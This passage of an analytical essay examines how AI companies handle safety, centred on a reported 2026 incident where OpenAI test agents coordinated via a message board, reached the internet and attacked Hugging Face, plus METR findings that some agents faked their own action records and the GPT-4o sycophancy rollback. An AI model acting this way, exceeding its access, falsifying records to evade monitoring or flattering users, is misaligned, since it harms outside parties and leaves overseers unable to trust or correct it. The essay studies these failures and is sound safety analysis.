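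None of this shows that the four companies are equally safe or unsafe. Comparing the rates at OpenAI and Anthropic would also be misleading. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500. According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July. If it launched 50,000, the 700 attackers were 1.4% of them, more than 300 times Anthropic's rate. But the first few agents to get out drew in hundreds of others, so these were not 700 separate failures. Anthropic also counted runs from many tests, while OpenAI's figure comes from one test that went badly wrong.

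Disclosure distorts the comparison too, since Anthropic found its cases only by searching through old records.

The same problem affects the best-known count of such events, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions.

| Where METR found the incidents | Number |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models that companies shared with it | 18 |
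| Documents that Anthropic published about its models | 21 |
| A blog post by OpenAI | 3 |
| Companies that asked METR not to name them | 2 |

Of the 24 incidents from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic. This mostly reflects how much each company chose to publish, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. METR also found more than 100 cases in its own tests in which a model had cheated, and selected 18 of them because they were interesting. It warns that companies may have missed or withheld much worse incidents.

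The list contains one finding about supervision that does not depend on comparing companies. No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if companies had applied it. The July agents came closer to defeating such monitoring. METR found that about 7% of the agents whose records it examined had faked parts of those records, though it saw only small trials. Even careful staff may therefore soon be less able to rely on an agent's own record of its actions.

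### What the outside inquiry did not cover

OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research work at its offices for a total of six days. They received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. METR praised the company for its openness and for inviting the team back twice to see more data.

But OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13, which excluded both the sighting in May and the response on July 19. Almost everything the investigators examined dated from July 7 or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions to investigate, all about the models, the agents' behaviour or the test. The investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well OpenAI had investigated.

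METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version, but METR could describe the scope and terms of its work. METR also admits it worried that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. It says this worry influenced some judgment calls in the drafting, but it stands by its conclusions.

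The public knows far more about why the agents acted as they did than about why the staff did. Anyone can read what an agent wrote to itself when it discovered the message board, but nearly everything known outside the company about the on-call staff's decision on June 27 comes from a few sentences by their employer.

OpenAI also had good reason to choose those sentences carefully. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that its handling of the incident would probably affect the price. A former employee said that friends still at the company had become reluctant to discuss the incident. OpenAI's report also left out the exact instructions it had given the agents, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

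Some of the missing evidence may still come out. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff handled the early signs. Sabin reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company and that other states have asked it to preserve internal documents. Messages written in June would be especially useful, because the writers did not yet know what would happen in July. Interviews under legal threat would be less useful, since staff would have reason to say as little as possible.

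According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents and independent researchers to lead or closely review the investigation of the worst ones. Investigators would be able to run the models, search the training data and interview staff. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. The proposal mostly concerns why the agents misbehaved, so an inquiry could follow it fully and still not explain why people let a test continue.

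### What human-factors analysis would add

Accident investigators in other industries study such decisions using an approach called "human factors", which looks for the causes of a person's mistake instead of treating the mistake as a full explanation of the accident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an example from aviation, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System. It sorts the causes of an accident into four levels, from the act itself to the organisation behind it.

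Ezell and colleagues adapt this approach to the errors of AI agents. For example, they ask whether an agent misunderstood its task or had more access than it needed. Investigators could also apply the original system to staff, and the questions below show how they might use it to study the advice of June 27.

| Level | Questions about the advice |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | What did the on-call staff think the agents were doing, and what did they expect to happen next? |
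| Preconditions | How many other alarms were they handling, and how often had hacking tests set off harmless ones? |
| Supervision | Had anyone told them about the sighting in May, and did anyone check their advice? |
| Organisation | Who could order a stop, and what would it have cost that person? |

The answers would help show how far individual judgment was to blame. If the staff knew about May, had plenty of time and could have stopped the test without suffering for it, they judged badly. If they were handling dozens of alarms and had never heard of the message board, most careful people would probably have given the same advice.

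An investigator would also notice that all three alarms came on weekends. The first was on Saturday, June 27, and the second was on Sunday, July 5, during the Independence Day weekend. The third was on Sunday, July 19, at about 5 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. With only three alarms this may be a coincidence, and OpenAI has not published how many people were on duty. But if the weekend staff were few or junior, or could not easily reach the people who had designed the test, the company could fix that with a rota.

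The method also draws attention to decisions that people made long before any alarm. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also let agents work on them for far longer than its customers can, and found that the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the board. Keeping those tasks in the test and setting the limit on effort probably both looked harmless, and the people who made these choices may not have realised they were making safety decisions.

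Investigators could put the same questions to staff at Anthropic, Meta and Google. At Anthropic, they could ask who was responsible for checking that the outside firm's environment had no internet connection, and whether that person knew it was their job. If staff at all four companies describe similar gaps in what they knew and could do, the case for a shared cause would be much stronger. If the on-call staff at one company stopped tests that others would have let run, researchers could ask whether those people were more careful or just had clearer instructions.

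## High-reliability organisations and whether AI companies could become one

Researchers use the term "high-reliability organisations" for organisations that run dangerous technology for decades with far fewer accidents than outsiders would expect. Most of their staff are not exceptional, so an AI company that learned to work the same way might depend less on hiring exceptional people.

### What researchers saw at sea and in control rooms

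In the 1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study three such organisations: the US Navy's aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. Its leaders were the political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, who had trained as a physicist. Another psychologist, Karl Weick, worked with them on the carrier study. The researchers went to sea with the crews, sat in control rooms, and interviewed and surveyed staff.

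*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes an aircraft carrier's flight deck where jets land about a minute apart, close to others loaded with fuel and weapons. Many of the crew are barely out of school, and people rotate to new posts so often that the ship is always training newcomers. Careful hiring therefore cannot be the main reason for the carriers' safety record, although long-serving petty officers pass on much of what they know.

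The researchers also found that staff followed written procedures and the chain of command in quiet periods, but when the pace rose, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem. La Porte and Consolini (1991), in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory*, describe the same shift among air traffic controllers. When one controller had too many aircraft to handle, colleagues gathered around the screen and pointed out possible conflicts. Once traffic eased, they went back to their own work and the usual hierarchy returned.

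A serious weakness of this research is that the Berkeley group chose organisations with good records and did not compare them with similar organisations that had bad ones, so some of the habits they admired may be just as common where accidents are frequent. Their definition of high reliability is also hard to apply, because it requires someone to estimate how many disasters could have happened but did not. Roberts proposed counting an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not.

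### The five principles

Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe condensed the research into five principles in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), which made the idea popular with managers. The examples below come from the carriers, air traffic control, and Paul Schulman's research at Diablo Canyon.

| Principle | What it means | A practice |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Treat small errors as signs of bigger trouble | When a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on deck, officers sent airborne planes to bases on land until someone found it. They commended the sailor the next day |
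| Reluctance to simplify | Keep more than one explanation open | At Diablo Canyon, departments with different views of how the plant worked argued over changes to procedures before making them |
| Sensitivity to operations | Know what is happening right now | Carrier crews listen to several radio and telephone channels at once, so someone is likely to overhear a mistake |
| Commitment to resilience | Be ready to recover from errors that nobody predicted | Air traffic controllers help an overloaded colleague without waiting for orders |
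| Deference to expertise | Let the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank | Any sailor on a carrier's deck may halt flight operations |

Deference to expertise needs both good staff and good procedures, though people who argue about AI companies often treat them as alternatives. On an aircraft carrier, even the most junior sailor who sees a danger has a duty to suspend flights without asking permission. Officers may review the decision afterwards, but they do not punish an honest mistake. The rule is formal and crews practise it, but it works only if a sailor notices the danger and decides to act.

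The rule makes one of the five premises, that an objection changes the decision, almost certain. With the invented figures used earlier, raising the probability of that premise from 0.1 to 1 would raise the chance that the same staff avert the harm from about 4% to 41%.

Such a rule uses up fuel and training time by diverting planes over one lost tool, which will usually turn out to be harmless. Kroll and colleagues argue that a safety culture can allow a junior pilot to override a senior one, but that the override holds only if the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. If the organisation reconsiders that decision each time, the junior pilot has to win an argument during an emergency.

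### Why Perrow expected accidents anyway

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some systems would have disasters however well people ran them. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control-room light suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Other readings suggested that the reactor held too much water, so operators cut the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. Each fault was minor, and the operators' decision made sense given what their instruments showed.

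Perrow called this a normal accident because it arose from the nature of the system. Two properties make such accidents likely. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly leads to the next, so people have little time or slack to intervene. A nuclear plant has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely harms another quickly.

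These two properties also call for opposite kinds of management. Unexpected interactions require people on the spot to use their own judgment, whereas tight coupling requires everyone to follow central orders immediately. Perrow doubted that an organisation could do both. The Berkeley researchers believed they had watched aircraft carrier crews do both by switching between them as the pace changed.

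Perrow's theory also explains why official estimates of risk can be far too low. Kroll and colleagues note that organisations often multiply the small chances that individual parts will fail, then ignore the tiny result. If an accident requires four safeguards to fail and each fails one time in 100, the calculation gives one accident in 100 million. But this assumes the failures are unrelated. If one flaw disables all four safeguards, as a shared software store did for OpenAI's supposedly separate tests, the chance may be closer to 1 in 100.

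AI agents clearly fit the first half of Perrow's description. Nobody at OpenAI planned for hundreds of agents to exchange messages and join an attack. The second half, tight coupling, depends partly on the company's choices. A reactor still needs cooling after operators shut it down, but a company can stop a test of AI agents and lose little except time and computing power. Tests can therefore be much less tightly coupled than a nuclear plant, provided that someone is watching and has the authority to stop them. A model that hospitals and banks already rely on is harder to switch off.

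### Near misses with nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long series of close calls in military records, although the decades without an accidental nuclear war had seemed to favour the Berkeley group.

One false alarm took place during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which was connected to other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead set off the alarm for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots had been told there would be no drills, so they had reason to think that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

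Sagan also found that extra safeguards could create new dangers. The US Air Force worried that the Soviet Union might destroy its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so it kept an armed B-52 bomber flying nearby to check on the base. In January 1968, one of these bombers, carrying four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed a few miles from the radar. None of the bombs produced a nuclear explosion. If one had, commanders might have mistaken it for a Soviet attack on the base.

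Organisations often failed to learn from such events because commanders who wanted to protect their units had reason to hide what had gone wrong or to blame someone junior. This undermines Weick and Sutcliffe's first principle, a preoccupation with failure, which works only if people report failures. The Carl Vinson's sailor might have kept quiet on a ship that punished carelessness.

La Porte and Rochlin replied that they had never claimed accidents were impossible, and had only tried to explain why some organisations have so few. Sagan's evidence can be read in more than one way. The officer on the runway did stop the fighters, and someone or something also kept each of the other close calls from becoming an accident, which an admirer can attribute to a resilient organisation and a critic to luck. It is hard to think of a safety record that would change either side's mind. After an accident,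 a supporter of high-reliability theory can say that the organisation had stopped following the principles, while a supporter of Perrow can say of any safe plant that its accident has not happened yet.

### Leveson's objection to both camps

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks both camps confuse reliability with safety. Reliability means that a part does what its specification requires, while safety means that the whole system does not cause unacceptable harm. NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, illustrates the difference. Investigators concluded that its sensors had probably registered a jolt as the legs unfolded, and that its software had treated this as touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The sensors and the software had both worked as their designers specified, so more reliable parts would not have prevented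 the crash.

In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues argue that Perrow was too pessimistic, because engineers can often remove dangerous interactions or add slack. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft miles apart and divide the sky into sectors, which gives them time to correct a mistake. But this also weakens the Berkeley group's case. If the system's design gives staff time to correct mistakes, their habits explain less of its safety record, and copying those habits in a system with less slack may not make it as safe.

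Leveson and colleagues also criticise leaving decisions to people on the spot. A sailor on an aircraft carrier can see a jet rolling towards a fuel hose, but in many systems nobody can see the hazard from one position, because it comes from how several people's decisions combine. Each decision may be sensible given what that person knows. This applies more to AI companies than to carriers. If an engineer gives agents access to a software store and a researcher asks the same agents to practise hacking, both may be excellent at their jobs and still not realise what the combination allows.

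Deference to expertise therefore requires that somebody has the relevant expertise. An AI company could give its on-call engineers the same power to stop work as the carrier's sailors, but engineers who specialise in network security might not recognise a warning sign in how a model behaves, and so might let a dangerous test continue. The company could address this by having both kinds of expert on duty, or by designing the test so that a single mistake does less damage.

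### Can an organisation adopt the principles?

Even if high-reliability organisations are safe because of their habits, other organisations may not be able to acquire those habits. The best evidence on this comes from hospitals, many of which have tried since the 2000s to copy the practices of aviation and nuclear power.

*Quality Improvement Initiative to Reduce Serious Safety Events and Improve Patient Safety Culture* (Muething et al., 2012) describes a programme at Cincinnati Children's Hospital that trained staff to prevent errors, changed how leaders handled safety, and studied the causes of past harm. Serious safety events fell from 0.9 to 0.3 per 10,000 patient-days, adjusted for the amount of outpatient care. Staff ratings of the hospital's safety culture got worse in the first year and improved later, so an AI company that surveyed its staff too early might abandon a programme that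 was working.

But this was one hospital, with no comparison group. Hospitals tend to start such programmes after a bad spell, and bad spells usually end anyway. Suppose a hospital averages ten serious events a year and starts a programme after a year with 15. Even if the programme does nothing, the hospital can expect ten the next year, a drop of a third. Cincinnati's improvement was larger and lasted, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. However, many other things change in a hospital over several years, and the hospital's own staff usually decide which events count as serious.

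Reviews of the wider evidence are cautious. *High-Reliability Health Care* (Chassin and Loeb, 2013) supports the approach but says that no hospital or health system had achieved consistent excellence throughout. *Implementation of High Reliability Organization Principles* (Veazie, Peterson and Bourne, 2019), a review for the US Department of Veterans Affairs, found that hospitals with thorough programmes reported fewer serious events, but most of the studies were before-and-after comparisons without a control group. These programmes also combine so many changes that nobody can tell which of them helped, whereas a single tool such as a surgical checklist is much easier to test.

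The evidence therefore gives AI companies some reason to try the principles, but a company's claim to have adopted them does little to justify trusting that company.

### What these organisations had that AI companies lack

Aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear plants also had advantages that did not come from their staff. Their technology was well understood and changed slowly, their leaders usually ranked safety above output, and most of these organisations answered to strong outside authorities.

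Understanding how a system works matters because testing alone cannot show that a disaster is extremely unlikely. In commercial aviation, designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. To be 95% confident of meeting that target through testing, a company would need about three billion hours without a failure. 10,000 AI agents running day and night would take 34 years to accumulate that many hours. Aircraft makers can make the claim sooner because they know how metal fatigues and how engines fail, so they can calculate most of the risk.

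AI developers have no such theory of how their models behave. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) uses the aviation figure only as an analogy, because AI has neither the accident statistics nor the stable, well-defined ways of failing that would make such a target meaningful. A general-purpose model can receive an effectively unlimited range of inputs, so no finite set of tests covers them all. Unlike a mechanical part, a model may also hide unsafe behaviour during a test. Kroll and colleagues put less weight on AI's novelty, pointing out that engineers have long dealt with surprising behaviour in ordinary software and that treating AI as unique gives companies an excuse to ignore what other industries have learned. Both points can be true, because old methods may prevent many accidents, such as those due to badly isolated networks, without enabling anyone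 to predict what a new model will do.

AI technology also changes quickly. An aircraft carrier can stay in service for half a century, so its crew can learn from faults that earlier crews found on the same ship. In three and a half years working on safety at OpenAI, David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models, about one every three and a half months. By the time staff have learned how one model behaves, they are probably testing the next.

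It is harder to say whether AI companies rank safety above output. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI cancelled the launch of its latest model after finding safety problems in tests, and stopped training its most advanced models, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). This suggests that OpenAI does not always put output first. But it made both decisions after its agents had attacked another company, when almost any organisation would have been careful.

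Older industries have not always put safety first either. Kroll and colleagues describe how, before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, the plant delayed a safety test for many hours so that nearby factories could keep their power and meet production quotas. The night shift then ran the test without recognising that the conditions were dangerous. The US Navy cut safety work from the overhaul of the submarine Scorpion and returned it to service early. The Scorpion later became the only submarine lost in an accident under the Navy's admired programme for keeping submarines watertight.

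The gap is probably widest in outside authority. Navaie notes that nuclear regulators require several independent layers of protection, continual checks on the assumptions behind a safety claim, and an explicit account of uncertainty. AI research has little of this. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their own limitations substantively, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an attack by an external team on its main claim. The sample was so small that the true share with outside checks could be as high as 28%, and only one person classified the papers. The researchers were candid about what they did not know, as conscientious people would be, but their field had hardly any system for finding what they had missed.

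### Robinson's case against trial and error

Robinson resigned and explained why in *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, an essay published in *The Atlantic* on October 3, 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he had helped draft OpenAI's preparedness framework, the policy on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards.

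In his essay, Robinson described his former colleagues as clever, hard-working people who "try to make good choices" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). But he thought the company was not taking the care it needed to as it rushed from launch to launch. If he is right, OpenAI is a counterexample to the strongest version of the claim, that conscientious staff are enough to make an AI organisation safe.

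Robinson mainly criticises "iterative deployment", OpenAI's term for releasing systems, looking for problems and strengthening safeguards in response. According to an extract in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and the failures grow as the systems become more capable. Robinson cites the attack on Hugging Face and asks readers to imagine agents that behave like ransomware gangs, run around the clock and lock hospitals out of their own computers.

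A former OpenAI employee wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", so that no single human mistake can cause a disaster (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). He argued that AI companies do not know how to work like this, but that people in other industries do. He also called for a new science of controlling autonomous agents, and said that new rules and laws would not be enough.

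An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. The spokesperson also said it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. The cancelled launch supports this reply. But most of these measures respond to problems that had already been discovered, which is the approach Robinson criticised.

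### The case for learning from use

OpenAI made its case for iterative deployment before this dispute began. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Sam Altman argued that releasing successively stronger systems gives people and governments time to adapt and lets the company learn from experience while the stakes are still fairly low. A company that kept its models secret for years would learn less about how people misuse them, and the first model the public encountered would be much more powerful.

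The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made this case more generally in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that societies become safer mainly by trying things, making mistakes and correcting them, and that demanding proof of safety in advance blocks the experience that would have made later technology safer. The history of nuclear power gives him some support. American plant operators set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, only after Three Mile Island, so part of the care that Robinson admires came from trial and error.

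Wildavsky's argument works when errors are small enough to survive and correct. La Porte and his colleagues studied organisations that could not rely on learning from errors, because they might not survive a serious one. Total harm can rise even as failures become rarer, if each failure does enough additional harm. Suppose a company has ten failures in its first year, each doing one unit of harm. It halves the number of failures every year, but its systems become more powerful and the harm from each failure triples every year. Total harm rises from 10 units to 15 in the second year and 22.5 in the third. If the harm per failure grew by only half each year, the total would fall to 7.5 and then to about 5.6. OpenAI and Robinson disagree mainly about which of these two hypothetical cases is closer to the truth.

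A company can also use trial and error for some risks and not others. Carrier pilots practise landing on runways ashore before they try it at sea. Likewise, an AI company could release a chatbot and learn from its use how often it gives bad recipe advice, but refuse to release agents to find out whether they will hack into hospitals.

The Hugging Face attack fits neither side's argument well. It began in an internal test, so neither slower releases nor longer safety reports before each launch would have prevented it. Robinson's case is stronger if it covers everything a company does with a powerful model, including research. Iterative deployment depends on a company being able to study a model safely before exposing anyone outside to it, and OpenAI was unable to do that in July 2026.

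### Why culture is hard to install

*Unsafe at any AUC*, the July 2026 paper by Kroll and colleagues, warns against assuming that a company with a broken culture, as Robinson says OpenAI has, can simply adopt a better one. It draws on the sociologist Susan Silbey's observation that engineers often talk about culture as if it were an operating system they could install. In this account, culture is a set of norms and habits that a group has built up over time, and it reflects who holds power. Culture affects which actions seem reasonable to people, but people still have to take those actions.

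A company could copy a visible feature of a careful organisation without the conditions that make it work. For example, it might appoint an official critic to argue against each launch. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had limited effect when the others could tell that the dissent was not sincere. The appointment might even leave the company worse off, if its leaders came to believe that somebody else was handling the doubts.

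Companies could still change. The same paper describes a success in the technology industry called site reliability engineering, which Google and other companies use to keep their services running. Its main tool is the "error budget". A company that promises a service will work 99.9% of the time has a budget of about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. Once that is used up, the team stops launching new features until the service is reliable again. Leaders can usually override this, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review.

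An error budget gives weight to an engineer's caution because staff settled whether to delay months earlier, when nobody had a launch to defend. It works partly because failures cost the company money and happen often enough to count. Neither is true of the disasters that worry Robinson. The acceptable number of those is zero, so a budget for them would show no problem until one had already happened.

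An AI company could set a limit on near misses instead. It might decide, for instance, that if an agent reaches the internet without permission even once, the company will stop all similar tests until someone has explained how. Staff would have a reason to look for near misses only if finding one did not count against them, and managers would have a reason to define near misses narrowly. Kroll and colleagues expect companies to keep such promises when safety also serves their long-term interests, as preventing outages and data loss does. When it does not, they think the pressure has to come from outside.

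## When a staff member's objection changes the decision

When no rule already requires work to stop, an employee who thinks a decision is dangerous can try to change it, leave, or say nothing. The argument's third premise is that careful staff speak up or act, and its fourth is that their view then changes the decision. The two premises are linked because people are less likely to object if they expect it to change nothing.

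### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty, their attachment to the organisation, makes them slower to leave and so gives complaints more time to work. A complaint also carries more weight if the person making it might leave.

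But exit can weaken voice. Hirschman saw Nigeria's state railway keep giving poor service even though lorries competed with it. The customers who cared most about service, and would have complained loudest, had switched to lorries. The railway could fall back on public money, so losing these customers did not force it to improve.

Leaving an organisation also does little to protect people from harm that reaches everyone. A researcher who leaves an AI company is still exposed to whatever it builds. Hirschman thought this kind of harm gave people a good reason to stay and argue, and also a convenient excuse for staying. He cited American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but kept their posts. President Johnson reportedly greeted one of them with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." Colleagues came to treat them as official doubters, whose objections everyone expected and could discount.

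### Why people who see a problem say nothing

In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees of various companies. About 85% had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with their boss. Many feared being seen as troublemakers or damaging a relationship, while others thought that speaking up would be pointless. The sample was small, and few of these people did hazardous work, but their reasons for staying silent matter for any remedy, because a promise not to punish objectors helps only those who are afraid and not those who think nobody will listen.

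In the earlier example, which used invented figures, staff judgment averted the harm about 4% of the time if objections rarely changed decisions. If staff notice that objecting is usually futile and become half as likely to speak up, the figure falls to about 2%.

People also follow unspoken rules about when they may object. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) found that employees commonly believe they should not speak up without solid data or a solution, go over their boss's head, or embarrass the boss in front of others. People can hold these beliefs even when their current manager is approachable. The belief about data is most harmful when a hazard is new, because the data often arrive after the accident. NASA's managers expected such data from Boisjoly when they asked him to quantify his concern about the O-rings.

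Having more witnesses may not make a problem more likely to be raised. *The Voice Bystander Effect* (Hussain, Shu and colleagues, 2019) found that employees were less likely to raise a problem when they thought their colleagues also knew about it. Suppose an employee would report a hazard 80% of the time when no one else knows about it, but only 40% of the time when two colleagues also know. If all three decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 78%, slightly lower than with a single witness.

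### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, joined the US Food and Drug Administration in August 1960. One of her first tasks was to review an application from the drug company William S. Merrell to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Under the law of the time, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the agency objected.

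Kelsey and two colleagues found the evidence of safety inadequate. Each time she told Merrell that its application was incomplete, the 60 days started again. The company contacted her or her superiors about 50 times, but her superiors supported her. Early in 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal that linked thalidomide to nerve damage, and she later asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. That November, doctors in Germany and Australia connected thalidomide to severe birth defects. It harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide. The agency counted 17 in the United States, where Merrell had given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for supposed trials.

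Kelsey did not know about the birth defects when she first refused to approve the drug. She did not need to, because the law let her hold it up as long as the evidence was incomplete, and her salary did not depend on its sales. A Merrell employee with the same doubts would have had to persuade the company to give up a valuable product. But a less careful reviewer with Kelsey's powers could have let the 60 days run out, so her judgment mattered too.

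### Yanosuke Hirai and the Onagawa nuclear plant

Yanosuke Hirai was a civil engineer and former vice president of Tohoku Electric Power, which built the Onagawa nuclear plant on Japan's north-east coast. From the late 1960s he sat on a committee that advised on the site, but he had no legal power over the plant. Early on, the company estimated that a tsunami there would be about three metres high. Hirai, who came from the region, knew of a great tsunami in the year 869 and argued for building almost 15 metres above the sea. Some colleagues thought about 12 metres would be enough.

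Tohoku Electric chose to build the plant on ground 14.8 metres high, behind a reinforced slope. People often mistake this figure for the height of a sea wall. The earthquake of March 2011 lowered the ground by about a metre, and the tsunami reached about 13 metres, less than a metre below the main site. The reactors shut down safely, and people from the ruined town took shelter in the plant. At Fukushima Daiichi, where the reactors stood on ground about 10 metres high, three of them melted down.

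Hirai had standing with the executives, who were willing to pay, and he made his case before construction, when moving the plant uphill was still fairly cheap. Engineers at Tokyo Electric Power, which ran Fukushima Daiichi, had a harder task because they were proposing expensive works at a plant that had operated for decades. In 2008 they reported that a tsunami there could reach an estimated 15.7 metres, and a senior executive asked for more study.

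The story of Hirai's persistence comes largely from former colleagues, and it became famous only after the 2011 tsunami showed that he had been right. An engineer who won an argument for a costly wall that no wave ever reached would probably not have become famous. The cases of Kelsey and Hirai are good evidence that one person can prevent a disaster, but not that this happens often.

### The ChatGPT update that felt "slightly off"

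In April 2025, OpenAI was about to release an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The company's testers had relevant expertise, but they lacked Kelsey's powers and Hirai's seniority. The new version turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release it.

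OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers because people sometimes prefer them. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The new version did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. But some staff who had spent time talking to it said that it "felt" slightly off. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly looked for harm by malicious users, so these staff members' doubts were only advisory. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, and began to withdraw it on April 28. It later said that the launch was "the wrong call".

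Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to let automated tests and user trials overrule the testers. However, while some testers worried about tone and style, none explicitly reported the actual problem, sycophancy, during the hands-on testing. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, points out that companies check something like hundreds of signals before a release, and that relying on a feeling seems risky.

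Whether OpenAI should have listened to its testers depends partly on how often they doubt updates that turn out to be fine. Suppose that 10 in every 100 updates are bad, and that testers doubt 8 of those and 18 of the 90 good ones. Blocking every update they doubt would stop 8 bad releases and delay 18 good ones. That is probably worth it if a delay lasts a week and a bad release affects hundreds of millions of people, but a manager who remembers the false alarms may disagree.

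OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release. It also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the numbers looked good. This second rule gives staff judgment formal weight in the decision, but OpenAI did not explain who would decide whether a doubt was serious enough. The best measure of whether the rule works would be the number of launches OpenAI has since delayed because of such doubts.

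### Leike and Coxon resign

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was set up to find ways to control AI far more capable than people. OpenAI had publicly pledged the team 20% of its computing power. Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, report that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for quite some time. He also said his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed.

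In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, the law professor Salib (2024) treats such resignations as strong evidence because of how much the staff give up. Someone who believes that AI could be catastrophic gives up perhaps the best chance to help by leaving the company with the best models to study. Salib concludes that safety staff would do this only if OpenAI had clearly stopped supporting their work. But Leike soon took a similar job at Anthropic, so he gave up less than Salib assumes. Sutskever, who knew much the same facts, said when he left that he was confident OpenAI would build safe general intelligence.

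Jacob Coxon had much less authority. He helped to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and resigned on September 8, 2026. In posts reported by Nolan, he wrote that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes it harder to accuse him of seeking money.

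Two senior colleagues who had not resigned supported him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks said companies keep building AI anyway because they face commercial pressure and fear less responsible competitors. If he is right, junior staff's lack of authority is only part of the problem, because worried people with authority also feel unable to stop.

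### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

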